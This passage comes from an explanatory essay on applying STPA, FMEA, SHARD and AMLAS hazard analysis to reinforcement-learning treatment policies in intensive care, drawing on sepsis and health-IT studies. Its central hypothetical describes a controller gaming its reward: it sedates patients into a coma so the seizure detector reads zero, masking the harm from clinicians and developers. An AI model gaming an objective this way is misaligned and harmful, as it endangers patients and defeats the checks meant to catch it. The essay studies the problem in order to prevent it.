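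The path that carries the command can also fail. The controller might command a lower dose while the pump stays at the old rate because a nurse locked it during a transfer. Sometimes the pump lowers the dose but the patient does not respond as expected, for example because a sedative has built up in the body over several days and takes many hours to clear. The controller would still receive the same zero from the detector, so it could not distinguish a slow recovery from a successful one.

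Other scenarios involve two controllers. For example, a nurse may give a vasopressor, which hides the low blood pressure that might have led a clinician to question the sedation. Each action is reasonable given the information available to the person or program taking it. Leveson and Thomas warn against reducing scenarios to lists of single causes such as "sensor fault" or "delayed reading", because such lists miss combinations like this one.

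### What a bedside-only diagram misses

Many teams would probably draw only the bedside loop, since that is where the patient is. They could still fill in the table for "increase sedative" and write the central scenario about the flat EEG. But when they asked why the controller would sedate a patient who responds to the drug, they could answer only that "the control algorithm is flawed". Their remedies would then be limited to bedside measures, such as a dose limit, an alarm or more frequent checks by nurses. These may help, but the next version of the policy would be trained on the same reward.

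Once the development loop is in the diagram, the team can treat the developers as a controller and analyse their commands in the same way. Each of the four sources of shortcuts described at the start then corresponds to an unsafe action.

| Source of the shortcut | Unsafe action by the developers | What the bedside loop alone would show |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | They set a reward that counts only seizures when the controller can also sedate | The harmful command, but not why the policy prefers it |
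| Blinded sensor | They score a suppressed EEG as a success | The misleading reading, but not its effect on training |
| Misleading records | They train on records that leave out why doctors chose a coma | At most an unexplained command |
| Lucky estimates | They release a policy whose preferred doses rest on a few patients | At most an unexplained command |

The timing error in sepsis research, in which the recorded blood pressure already reflects the dose, is an example of misleading records. Researchers introduce it while preparing the data, so a diagram of the bedside cannot show it.

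A version of the central scenario also occurs in the development loop. The developers judge a policy by its estimated return, which in this example comes from the same detector that the controller uses. When the policy learns to use the sedative, the return rises to zero, its maximum, and the developers conclude that the policy has improved. A flat EEG makes both the clinicians' display and the developers' evaluation misleading, so the two are not independent checks on the controller. If the developers later retrain the policy on records from its own use, those records will contain many more patients with deep sedation and a count of zero, so the shortcut will seem to have better support in the data than before.

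Once the diagram includes developers, it needs a boundary, because managers, regulators and suppliers influence them too. Leveson and Thomas suggest drawing it around the parts that the designers have some control over, which here include the reward, the training records and the decision to release. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that STPA can inform the design from the beginning as well as examine a system already in use. Starting early helps because a team that finds the sedation shortcut before training can change the reward or take the sedative away from the controller. After deployment, the same finding may mean retraining the policy and repeating its evaluation.

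### The analysis of US Veterans Affairs systems

The seizure controller is imaginary, but hospitals already use simpler software, called clinical decision support, to guide treatment. It consists of alerts, reminders, standard sets of orders and similar aids in the electronic health record. In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied STPA to such software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where it ran on a commercial record system, Oracle Cerner Millennium. People write the software's rules, and the analysis did not cover any learned policy.

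The team started from six losses, including serious injury to patients, staff burnout and unaffordable care. They defined three main hazards: a patient receives substandard care, the technology is unusable in clinical practice, or unauthorised people gain access to patient data. One of the more detailed hazards is that the record does not accurately reflect the patient's condition, which resembles H-4 in the seizure example.

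The control structure is mostly people. Clinical councils, made up of clinicians in each specialty, request new rules. A health IT team decides whether each request is technically feasible and writes the rule. The decision support software then issues alerts to clinicians, who treat patients. The wider diagram includes the software vendor, hospital administrators, regulators, insurers and standards bodies, but the analysts concentrated on the health IT staff, the clinicians and the software because the research contract limited their time.

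The main text highlights 13 unsafe control actions: seven by the health IT team, four by clinicians, one by a clinical council and only one by the software, which fails to generate an alert when the server is overloaded. The longer list in the appendix includes a clinician continuing a treatment after it has had its full effect, when a longer course has dangerous side effects. This is the same type of unsafe control action as the seizure controller applying the sedative for too long.

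The most serious findings concern rules already in use. The VA had about 4,000 rules and three or four people to manage them. No one was formally responsible for checking whether a rule still matched clinical guidelines, helped or had side effects. The health IT team learned of broken rules mainly when clinicians chose to report them. Detailed logs disappeared after 30 days, which made older faults hard to diagnose. About a third of the rules came from the vendor, and some were several versions out of date.

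Even the data that the VA kept could mislead. The system recorded overrides for about 90% of alerts, but it counted an override even when an alert was purely informational and offered only an "OK" button. The true rate for alerts that called for action could be quite different, so the raw figure is not a reliable guide to which alerts clinicians found useless or which ones to remove.

In one case, a rule that worked correctly still created a hazard. It updated the weight used to calculate drug doses whenever staff recorded a new measurement. Staff on hospital wards valued the rule because doctors often forgot to enter a dosing weight. But oncologists needed the weight to stay fixed during a course of chemotherapy, so an automatic update after a routine visit made their treatment plans inaccurate. The seizure controller's reward has a similar problem, because it applies one rule to patients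 who need different treatment.

Thomas and colleagues grouped the causes into seven factors, including missing feedback, too few staff and unclear ownership. They made five recommendations, including that the VA give every rule a formal owner and carry out hazard analysis before problems reach patients. They found no sign that the vendor or the VA was doing effective hazard analysis, and no apparent government requirement to do so. They also cited a 2016 survey in which 93% of chief medical information officers reported at least one malfunction of decision support in the previous year.

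The report shows that STPA can be carried out on a large clinical system and produce specific findings. It offers less evidence about whether the findings reduce harm, because it does not measure outcomes before and after any change. Many of the scenarios came from interviews with staff, who already knew about some of the problems. Leveson and Thomas, who wrote the handbook, also co-wrote the report, and they state that neither the unsafe control actions nor the scenarios are exhaustive. MIT's related 2023 STPA of US laboratory data drew on interviews with fifty people and identified hundreds of unsafe actions and causal scenarios.

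*Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Kim, 2025) gives the closest parallel to the quiet EEG. In Kim's example, a hospital has an alert for patients who have taken a certain drug for a long time without a required laboratory test. The record system changes the drug's internal code, but the health IT team does not update the rule, so the alert fails to appear when it should. The team may take the absence of alerts to mean that the rule is working. Staff could test the rule by entering a test patient who is overdue for the laboratory test and checking whether the alert appears. For the seizure controller, the equivalent check is to lighten the sedation at agreed times, when it is safe, and have a specialist read the EEG.

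## FMEA applied to the terms of a reward function

STPA found the sedation shortcut by working back from harm to the patient. FMEA works forward from a list of parts to identify how each could fail and what would follow. Healthcare adopted the method from the aerospace and car industries in the early 1990s, according to *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012). *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021) notes that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, asks them to carry out a forward-looking risk assessment such as FMEA every year. A reward function looks like a good subject for FMEA because it has few parts and its designers have written them all down.

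### How an FMEA proceeds

Device makers usually list components, such as a sensor or a pump, while hospitals usually list the steps of a process. For each entry, a team of people with different expertise records the ways it could fail (the failure modes), the effects and causes of each failure, and the checks that already exist. The team then scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity $S$ is how much harm the failure could do, occurrence $O$ is how often it is likely to happen, and detectability $D$ is how likely it is to escape notice, so a high $D$ means that the failure is hard to detect. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

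$$\text{RPN}=S\times O\times D$$

It runs from 1 to 1,000, and teams generally deal with the highest numbers first.

*Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case from a Finnish children's hospital. After incident reports raised concern, three people met for two hours to examine the glass bottles in which staff pasteurised breast milk. They listed five failure modes and chose a different type of bottle, which they expected to help with four. Another team, looking at Botox treatment, listed difficulty in applying a cast but planned no action because the unit had just introduced an illustrated manual. The hospital used shorter scales with a maximum product of 100, so its scores are not comparable with those from a 10-point scale.

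### The parts of the seizure controller

In an FMEA of the seizure controller's objective, the parts are the reward terms, the EEG detector and the data fields used in training.

Asking how each part could fail, as FMEA normally does, would reveal faults such as a missing reading or a reversed sign. It could easily miss the sedation shortcut, because no part has malfunctioned when a coma brings the count to zero. It is more useful to ask how each part could be satisfied without benefiting the patient. This is an adaptation of FMEA, and it hasn't been used for decades as the ordinary method has.

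Published lists of reinforcement learning faults can help a team fill in the rows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes errors in how a program handles the end of an episode. *muPRL* (2024), a catalogue of real faults in such programs, includes rewards that do not cover everything the program might do. For the seizure controller, these two faults lead to the third and second rows below, respectively.

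| Part | How it could be satisfied without benefit | Effect on the patient | Existing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward term: seizure-minutes | Sedation counted as seizure control | Avoidable coma, infection, low blood pressure | Clinicians can see the doses |
| Sensor: EEG detector | An unreadable hour counts as an hour without seizures | Seizures continue untreated | A specialist reads the EEG if a clinician asks |
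| End of the record | Death ends the hourly deductions | The reward can favour a dangerous dose | None in the reward |
| Data field: sedative dose | A nurse gives a sedative by hand and the field omits it | The policy overrates the antiseizure drug | The paper drug chart, if someone compares it |

The third row is easy to overlook. With the discount factor of 0.99 used earlier, a patient who has 18 seizure-minutes an hour for 48 hours produces a return of about −689. If the same patient dies after 24 hours and the record stops there, the return is about −386. Death therefore earns a higher return than survival with continuing seizures. A deduction for death would correct this if it outweighed all the hourly deductions that death could prevent.

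The table also lists only existing parts, so it has no row for a term that the designers left out, and more careful work on the existing rows would not fill this gap. Infection appears above only because someone followed the seizure term through to its effects. Delirium and untreated pain might never appear, since they have nothing to do with any part of this reward or its sensor. The team can reduce the gap by adding the controller's two drugs to the list of parts and asking what harm each can do, an approach borrowed from STPA.

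### One row scored

The team might give "sedation counted as seizure control" a severity of 9, because a long, unnecessary coma can lead to a fatal infection or lasting injury. It might rate detectability at 8, meaning hard to detect, because the sedative also brings the displayed seizure count to zero.

Occurrence is harder. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) sets the bottom of the scale at a frequency below 0.01% and the top at one above 5%. Hospital teams can estimate such frequencies from experience or incident reports, but an untrained policy has no history. A team that expects training to miss the shortcut might choose 2, and one that expects training to find it might choose 9:

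$$9\times2\times8=144\qquad\qquad 9\times9\times8=648$$

Each extra point of occurrence adds 9 × 8 = 72 to the product. With occurrence at 2, an extra point of severity adds only 2 × 8 = 16, and an extra point of detectability adds 9 × 2 = 18. The product is therefore most sensitive to occurrence, the score the team knows least about.

An occurrence score normally expresses how often an error happens, and a nurse may misread a label once in a thousand times. A trained policy tends to do the same thing whenever it meets the same recorded state, so the uncertainty here is about whether it has learned the shortcut. A policy that has learned it may sedate nearly every patient who responds to the drug, which is far above 5%, while one that hasn't may never do so. A compromise score of 5, which gives a product of 360, describes neither policy.

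Before treating any patients, the team can use the reward to estimate occurrence instead of guessing. In the opening example, deep sedation earned the highest possible return, so the team should score occurrence at 9 until there is evidence to the contrary. Once a policy exists, but before it treats anyone, engineers can run it on the recorded states of patients who were doing well on the drug and count how often it recommends deep sedation.

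### What multiplication does to the scores

The three scales are ordinal, so they rank failures without fixing the distances between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. An explanation in Quality Digest compares such scores with temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, which also can't be meaningfully multiplied because their zero points are arbitrary. Ordinal scores have even less structure, since the steps between them need not be equal.

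This can change which failure comes first. Suppose a loose electrode creates noise that the detector mistakes for seizures, and the team scores this failure 5 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 5 for detectability. The product is 150, slightly above the 144 for the sedation shortcut. If the team then relabels the top of the severity scale so that 9 becomes 20 and 10 becomes 25, the shortcut's product rises to 320 while the electrode's stays at 150. The relabeling changes neither the order of severities nor anyone's opinion of the failures.

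Shebl and colleagues also set out the objections to the risk priority number that Bowles raised in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005). Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products. The highest is 1,000 and the next is 900, so equal steps in the scores do not produce equal steps in the result. Very different failures can also tie. A nuisance with a severity of 2, an occurrence of 9 and a detectability of 8 has a product of 144, the same as the sedation shortcut when its occurrence is scored 2.

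Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*. Nine physicists from different Canadian cancer centres scored 63 failure modes in radiotherapy. Treating a patient with the wrong version of a plan, which can cause a major dose error, scored 72, the same as a collision between parts of the machine. The physicists also found that adding or removing failure modes changed which ones fell in the top quarter and so counted as high priority.

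The physicists compared the product of the three scores with Action Priority, a method the car industry introduced in 2019. It uses a look-up table to sort failures into high, medium and low priority, giving severity the most weight and detectability the least. For each failure, they used the lowest occurrence, the highest severity and the average detectability that anyone had given it. The traditional rules then selected 30 failure modes, and the table selected seven of those 30. The shorter list is easier to act on, but it left out 16 failure modes with a severity of 8 or more, including a collision with a patient. A serious shortcut could be left off the list in the same way if the team scored its occurrence optimistically.

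The table does correct one misleading feature of the product. If the designers add an alarm that reduces the shortcut's detectability score from 8 to 4, the product halves, although the policy is still biased towards sedation. Rangel and colleagues favour preventing failures over detecting them for this reason. They also point out that none of the three scores records how many patients a failure affects, and suggest adding a fourth factor that does. That factor would matter a great deal for a learned policy, which can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that installs it. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) proposes a different method, which ranks failures without first turning qualitative judgements into arbitrary numbers.

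A cut-off can make the exact product less important. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* examined failure modes with a product of 100 or more, which it calls a practical threshold. The sedation shortcut meets this threshold whether its product is 144 or 648. With an occurrence of 1, its product is 72, which is below the threshold, but the radiotherapy guidance that the Canadian physicists followed also selects any failure with a severity of 8 or more. A rule based on severity alone is safer for a shortcut whose frequency is unknown.

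### Charging for the sedative

The usual remedy for the sedation row is to add a penalty for the sedative to the reward, and designers of sepsis policies have used penalties in a similar way. Let $m$ be the reported seizure-minutes in an hour, $u$ the units of sedative given and $c$ the penalty per unit:

$$r=-m-cu$$

Suppose deep sedation takes 10 units an hour and brings the count to zero, so it scores $-10c$. The limits on $c$ then differ between three patients.

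| Patient | Seizure-minutes left on the antiseizure drug | Appropriate treatment | Required penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Drug alone | $10c>4$, so $c>0.4$ |
| B | 12 | Deep sedation | $10c<12$, so $c<1.2$ |
| C | 12 | Drug alone | $10c>12$, so $c>1.2$ |

A penalty of 0.8 gives the right result for A and B, but no single $c$ works for both B and C. B could be in refractory convulsive status and C could have non-convulsive seizures, the same pair for which the flat hourly penalty failed in the opening example. A more elaborate formula that used only the count and the dose would not help. For example, squaring the dose or applying the penalty only above some limit would still give B and C identical scores for identical treatment.

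A charge per unit creates a further problem, because the controller can reduce the charge by giving a partial dose. Suppose 5 units remove five-sixths of the remaining seizure-minutes. Patient B then has 2 left at that dose, and full sedation scores better only if $10c<2+5c$, or $c<0.4$. Patient A has about 0.67 left at 5 units, so the drug alone scores better only if $c$ is above about 0.67. No penalty now suits both patients. If 5 units removed half of the seizure-minutes, the original range of 0.4 to 1.2 would still work. Designers therefore need to know how the sedative's effect changes with dose before they can tell whether any penalty works, even for patients who differ in their seizure counts.

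A clinician could supply the missing fact by recording whether the patient has a current indication for deep sedation. With an all-or-nothing choice of dose, a penalty of 0.8 when there is an indication and 1.5 when there is not would give the right result for all three patients. The new field needs its own row in the FMEA, because a tick that nobody removes would keep the lower penalty in force after the indication had ended. Old records may also lack the field, which would leave a policy trained offline without reliable examples of the distinction. The penalty needs a row too, because the controller could avoid it by giving more of the antiseizure drug if that drug is itself sedating at high doses.

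### Whether separate teams find the same failures

Everything so far assumes that someone thinks of the right row. Shebl, Franklin and Barber tested this in 2009 by asking two teams, from two hospitals in the same English NHS trust, to analyse the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarises the results. Each team listed about 50 failure modes, but only 17 appeared on both lists. One team's risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518, and the teams disagreed on the five most serious failures. One team made 26 recommendations and the other made 39, and nine were the same.

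The overlap gives a rough idea of what both teams missed. If they had searched independently and every failure had been equally easy to find, an overlap of 17 would imply about

$$\frac{50\times50}{17}\approx147$$

failure modes in all, of which the two teams together found 83. Some failures are easier to think of than others, which makes this estimate too low.

Shebl and colleagues later compared the teams' lists with 22 relevant incidents from three years of the trust's records. Thirteen were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, which neither team had included even though they were the most common type of reported incident. The sample is small, and staff do not report every incident, but the comparison shows that two experienced teams can miss the same ordinary failure.

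The study in Sri Lanka by Anjalee and colleagues is more favourable. Two teams of pharmacists analysed how one hospital dispensed medicines to outpatients and listed 48 and 42 failure modes. The paper counts 69 of these 90 entries as common to both teams. Its detailed table instead contains 42 distinct failure modes, 24 of them shared, but even this is a much larger overlap than in England. However, the teams had less opportunity to differ, because all the members were pharmacists in the same department and the same researcher led both sets of meetings. People with the same background may also miss the same things, so a large overlap does not prove that the list is complete. The scores still varied. For writing the wrong dose or frequency on a label, one team's product was 36 and the other's was 6, on a scale with a maximum of 100.

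Radiotherapy studies show similar disagreement. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, two centres that used the same technique shared only six of their 20 highest-scoring failure modes. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that before discussion, individual scores for 17 of 34 failure modes differed by more than 5 points on at least one scale. The Canadian physicists found detectability the hardest score to agree on, which is a particular concern when a shortcut masks its own effects.

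For the seizure controller, the evidence supports using at least two teams that work separately and then combine their lists. One should include neurologists and intensive-care nurses, and the other should include people who know how reinforcement learning exploits rewards. This would take considerable staff time. Westgard quotes an estimate of 96 hours for a typical hospital FMEA, and the Finnish hospital abandoned seven of 19 proposed analyses because participants lacked time. Teams could save some time by spending less of it on scores they cannot reproduce. There is little evidence on whether the effort reduces harm. Färlin-Helin and colleagues observe that FMEA studies usually recommend corrective actions but seldom report fewer failures afterwards.

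### An FMEA of a clinical AI system

The Radiation Planning Assistant is a web-based system that outlines organs and tumours on a scan and produces a radiotherapy plan for staff to review. Experts had already analysed it twice, listing 68 failure modes for one type of plan and later 290 for the wider workflow, 126 of them specific to automation. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could find more. Team members used four models in their own ways and obtained 190 suggestions. After removing those that were vague, irrelevant or duplicated, they were left with 79 failure modes that the earlier analyses had not included.

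The experts considered most of the additions minor, giving them an average risk priority number of 36. Only three exceeded 125, a threshold from one of the earlier studies. The language models gave the same failures an average score of 110, mainly because they rated them as more severe and harder to detect. Nair and colleagues did not compare either set of scores with recorded incidents, so the experts' lower scores are not necessarily more accurate. The study better supports using language models to add failures to the list than to rank them.

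The highest-scoring addition was that staff would skip their own quality checks because they assumed the software had already done them. The experts gave it 8 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 9 for detectability, a product of 360. Users at two South African centres thought this complacency was plausible but said that reviews by their physicists and oncologists made a missed check less likely. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* notes that several studies found user error to be a major type of failure even when most of the work is automated. The seizure controller needs a similar row for clinicians who see a count of zero and stop examining the patient.

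None of the ten highest-scoring additions concerns the objective used to train the software. The planning system also differs from a clinical controller because it produces a plan for review instead of adjusting treatment hour by hour. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a more general method, AI-FMEA, which covers failures that originate in data, models, tools, people, attacks and governance, and links each one to causes, warning signs and controls. Its model failures include shortcut learning, which usually means that a model relies on incidental cues in its data. The reward function is not one of its main categories, so a team using AI-FMEA for a learned controller would have to add the reward's terms to the list of parts.

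## Two sepsis policies changed after a hazard analysis

Checking each part of a system separately can miss a danger that comes from the change between two acceptable outputs. A low vasopressor dose may suit a patient, and a high one may suit the same patient an hour later, but a sudden jump between them can be harmful. Researchers in York and Bradford tested a learned sepsis policy for such jumps. A second team, which included designers of the AI Clinician, listed doses that would be dangerous in particular patients. Both teams counted unsafe recommendations before and after retraining their policies.

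### Guidewords in a sepsis workflow

HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Study) comes from the chemical industry. A team follows each flow of material through a plant and uses a fixed list of guidewords to ask how the flow could depart from the design, for example by stopping or reversing. SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which goes back to Pumfrey's *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (1999), applies the same idea to information passing through a computer system. Its guidewords are omission, commission (something happens that nobody intended), early, late and incorrect.

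*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) applied SHARD to a policy related to the AI Clinician. Some of the same people designed it, and it chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, but it used a neural network instead of a table of patient states. Its reward was +15 if the patient was alive at 90 days and −15 if not, with smaller intermediate rewards for changes in lactate and in an organ failure score.

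The researchers began by drawing the clinical workflow. A doctor proposes a dose, sees the policy's recommendation and makes the final decision. A nurse then gives the drug. Because the doctor proposes a dose before seeing the recommendation, researchers can later measure how much the recommendation changes the decision. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers then applied the guidewords to vasopressor delivery.

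| Guideword | Hazard |
|---|---|
| Omission | The patient receives no vasopressor |
| Commission | The patient receives an unnecessary vasopressor |
| Incorrect | The patient receives the wrong vasopressor |
| Incorrect | The patient receives the wrong dose |
| Incorrect | The dose changes suddenly from one step to the next |
| Late | The patient receives the vasopressor late |

The team dropped the prompt "early" because researchers still disagree about whether starting vasopressors sooner helps. That is a fair reason not to call early treatment a hazard, but the prompt was relevant to one of the policy's largest departures from practice. The policy recommended vasopressors 38% of the time, while doctors gave them 15% of the time.

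Someone needed medical knowledge, beyond the word "incorrect", to think of comparing two consecutive doses. The body clears half of a dose of norepinephrine within seconds or minutes, so doctors change the dose gradually. A sharp drop can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can cause dangerously high pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm.

It is also unclear whether the guidewords led to the discovery. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) had already described the same hazard, test and repair. It takes the hazard from clinical practice and does not mention SHARD. The later analysis put the hazard in context and traced its causes, but a clinician who knew how doctors adjust vasopressors could have suggested the test without that analysis.

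### Nineteen causes of a sudden change

SHARD traces a hazard backwards through the workflow. A sudden change in dose may start with the nurse who gives the drug, the doctor's decision, the policy's recommendation, or the data behind that recommendation. Jia and colleagues found 19 possible causes.

| Where the cause arises | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the drug | 6 | A kinked line, a failed pump, a miscalculated dose |
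| The doctor's decision | 3 | The doctor does not check the current dose, or accepts a sharp change that the policy recommends |
| Design and training of the policy | 5 | The inputs are insufficient, the reward function is coarse, the training data are inappropriate |
| The patient's data | 5 | Another patient's test results, a value in the wrong units |

The causes on the ward are specific enough to act on. A hospital can fit an alarm for a blocked line or require a second person to check a calculation. But the five causes in the policy's design would fit almost any learned controller. "Reward function is coarse" also describes the hypothetical seizure controller, and it doesn't indicate what the reward leaves out or which way the policy will err.

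The team turned these five causes into five requirements, such as an "appropriate" reward function and a cost function that penalises hazardous behaviour. The cost function is the quantity that training minimises, and it is separate from the reward. A sixth, higher-level requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be "close to clinician practice". Jia and colleagues judged that the organ-failure and lactate terms met the reward requirement, although neither term depends on how fast the dose changes. They judged that the other four lower-level requirements were met too, then tested the trained policy against the sixth.

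### From 35% to 8%

For each of 2,160 test patients, the researchers found the largest change in vasopressor dose between consecutive steps. They counted a change above 0.75 µg/kg/min as hazardous. Doctors rarely give more than 1.0 µg/kg/min in total, and doses above 0.5 count as high. The estimated returns below come from the 2020 paper, which reports 57 patients for the clinicians instead of 60.

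| Policy | Patients with a change above 0.75 | Share | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% | 7.16 |
| Original policy | 756 | 35% | 10.9 |
| Modified policy | 170 | 8% | 8.07 |

After seeing the 35%, the researchers made two changes. They gave the policy a new input, the change in dose relative to the previous step, and they added a term to the cost function:

$$\lambda_2\max\left(|\Delta|-0.75,\;0\right)$$

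Here $\Delta$ is the recommended dose minus the dose in the previous step, and $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The papers report the effect of the two changes together, so it is hard to tell which one worked. The penalty, as printed, may have had little effect. Training adjusts a neural network's weights by calculating how a tiny change in them would alter the loss. The recommended dose is one of five fixed levels, and a tiny change in the weights nearly always leaves it at the same level, so the printed penalty would give the training procedure no direction in which to adjust the weights. The published code may handle this differently. The new input may also be flawed. If the "current" dose is the one the doctor gave in the same step for which the policy is choosing, the input reveals the doctor's decision, which is the timing error described earlier for other sepsis policies.

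The requirement sets no margin for how close a policy must be to clinician practice, so it does not settle whether 8% is close enough. The modified policy closed 84% of the gap between the original policy and the doctors. It still recommended sudden changes for nearly three times as many patients as the doctors did, and with 2,160 patients that difference is far too large to be chance. A hospital would pass the policy if it accepted one extra such patient in 20, but not if it required the doctors' own rate.

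Jia and colleagues conclude that the modified policy meets the requirement because it satisfies the five lower-level requirements. This is weak support, since they had judged that the original policy also satisfied those five, even though it recommended sudden changes for 35% of patients. A requirement for an "appropriate" reward or cost function is too vague for a policy to fail.

The doctors' 3% is also hard to use as a benchmark, because many of the test patients never received a vasopressor and so could not have a sudden change in dose. The modified policy recommended vasopressors 24% of the time, down from 38%, so some of the improvement may simply reflect less use of the drug. Counting sudden changes only among patients on a vasopressor would help separate this effect from steadier dosing. The count also comes from old records, in which each new measurement reflects the doctor's last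 dose and not the policy's. It measures how unstable the policy's advice is along those histories, but a patient whom the policy had actually treated might have had more sudden changes or fewer.

The modified policy lost about three-quarters of the original's estimated advantage over the doctors. Gradual dosing may give up a real benefit, or much of the advantage may never have been real. Large jumps in dose are rare in the records, so their estimated values are based on few patients.

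### A jump just under the threshold

The policy chooses among five vasopressor levels, and the paper represents each by its median dose: 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 µg/kg/min. Only a jump to or from the top level can approach the threshold.

| Previous dose | Next dose | Change | Penalised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.786 | 0.786 | Yes |
| 0.04 | 0.786 | 0.746 | No |
| 0.135 | 0.786 | 0.651 | No |
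| 0.27 | 0.786 | 0.516 | No |

The penalty therefore covers only one pair of dose levels, in either direction. A policy could avoid it by going from 0 to 0.04 in one step and from 0.04 to 0.786 in the next, although the small first dose makes little difference to the patient and the second step raises the dose almost twentyfold. This is an inference from the published dose levels, and the paper does not report such a pattern. The 2020 paper describes the modified policy's recommendations as much smoother, which is some evidence against it.

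The published percentages could not show whether the policy had replaced penalised jumps with slightly smaller ones, because the test uses the same threshold as the penalty. Counting changes above 0.5 would include all four rows of the table and show whether this had happened.

Lowering the penalty's threshold to 0.5 would penalize every increase to the top dose, even from 0.27, though some patients in severe shock need that dose. The dose levels are too coarse for any threshold to work well. The top level covers doses from 0.45 to 1.005, so a real increase from 0.44 to 0.46 counts as a change of 0.516, while an increase from 0.46 to 1.0 counts as no change.

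Jia and colleagues used their results to build a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe for a stated use. They developed the argument only for sudden changes in dose, not for the other five vasopressor hazards or any of the fluid hazards. To help doctors judge the policy's advice, the evidence includes a ranking of the patient measurements that most influence whether it recommends a vasopressor. The ranking does not take the size of the dose into account, so it would not help a doctor recognise an unjustified jump from 0.04 to 0.786.

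### AMLAS and four dangerous scenarios

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) examined the AI Clinician following the principles of AMLAS. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the learned component, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Developers collect evidence for a safety case at each stage and return to an earlier stage when the model fails a requirement.

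AMLAS relies on a separate analysis to identify hazards. It takes the system's safety requirements from that analysis and records the assumption that they are correct. If the analysis missed a hazard, the safety case will probably miss it too, however good the other evidence is.

Under the method, requirements must also state how much risk is acceptable, for example as a margin above or below an existing system's performance. "Close to clinician practice" names the existing system but not the margin. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example, applying the approach to a simulated delivery vehicle. A HAZOP suggested that about 20 time steps inside unsafe zones would put the goods at substantial risk, so the team set a limit of 20 steps, which anyone can check a trained policy against.

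Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, though they expected parts of it to help with reinforcement learning. Imrie and colleagues argue that it does not apply directly to reinforcement learning. They replace the fixed datasets with plans for training, testing and verification, and they judge sequences of actions because single actions often do not show whether a policy is safe. For example, a sudden change in dose can be unsafe even when each dose looks acceptable alone.

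In the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Festor and Komorowski describe how the work on the AI Clinician began. Jia identified a potential hazard in the AI Clinician's lack of hard-coded rules to stop it from making obviously dangerous decisions. The clinicians on the team specified what the policy might do without such rules by choosing four scenarios, which cover too little and too much of each drug. In the table, MAP is mean arterial pressure and CVP is central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart and a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. Both are in mmHg.

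| Scenario | Patient | Decision counted as unsafe | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL/hour of fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min of vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP at most 55, CVP at most 5 | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| D | MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL/hour of fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

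### Retraining with a 30-point penalty

Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from the reward for every recorded decision that matched one of the scenarios, then retrained the policy. They found by trial and error that 30 points were needed to change the policy's behaviour.

Clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions across 984,269 decision points. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079, and the retrained version 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians. The original policy already achieved more than half of that reduction. Only about 158,000 decision points met the conditions of any scenario, and among those the unsafe share was 13.6% for clinicians, 12.7% for the original policy and 12.0% for the retrained one. (The clinicians' counts in the table add up to exactly 1,000 more than 21,489, perhaps because some decisions fall under two scenarios or because one of the figures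 is a misprint.)

The original policy did significantly better than the clinicians in every scenario except C, which has the fewest cases. The significance test treats each decision as independent. But a patient with low blood pressure at one step often still has it at the next, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Nearly 19,000 unsafe decisions remained despite a penalty of 30 points each, possibly because of how the AI Clinician groups patients. If the retrained policy kept the original's 750 states, it had to give the same advice to everyone in a state. If one patient in ten in a state has a MAP below 55, withholding treatment there incurs an average penalty of only 3 points, so the policy will still withhold it if treatment otherwise looks more than 3 points worse for the group as a whole. A hard-coded rule that checked each patient's own blood pressure would have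 removed every such decision and addressed Jia's original concern more directly than a penalty does.

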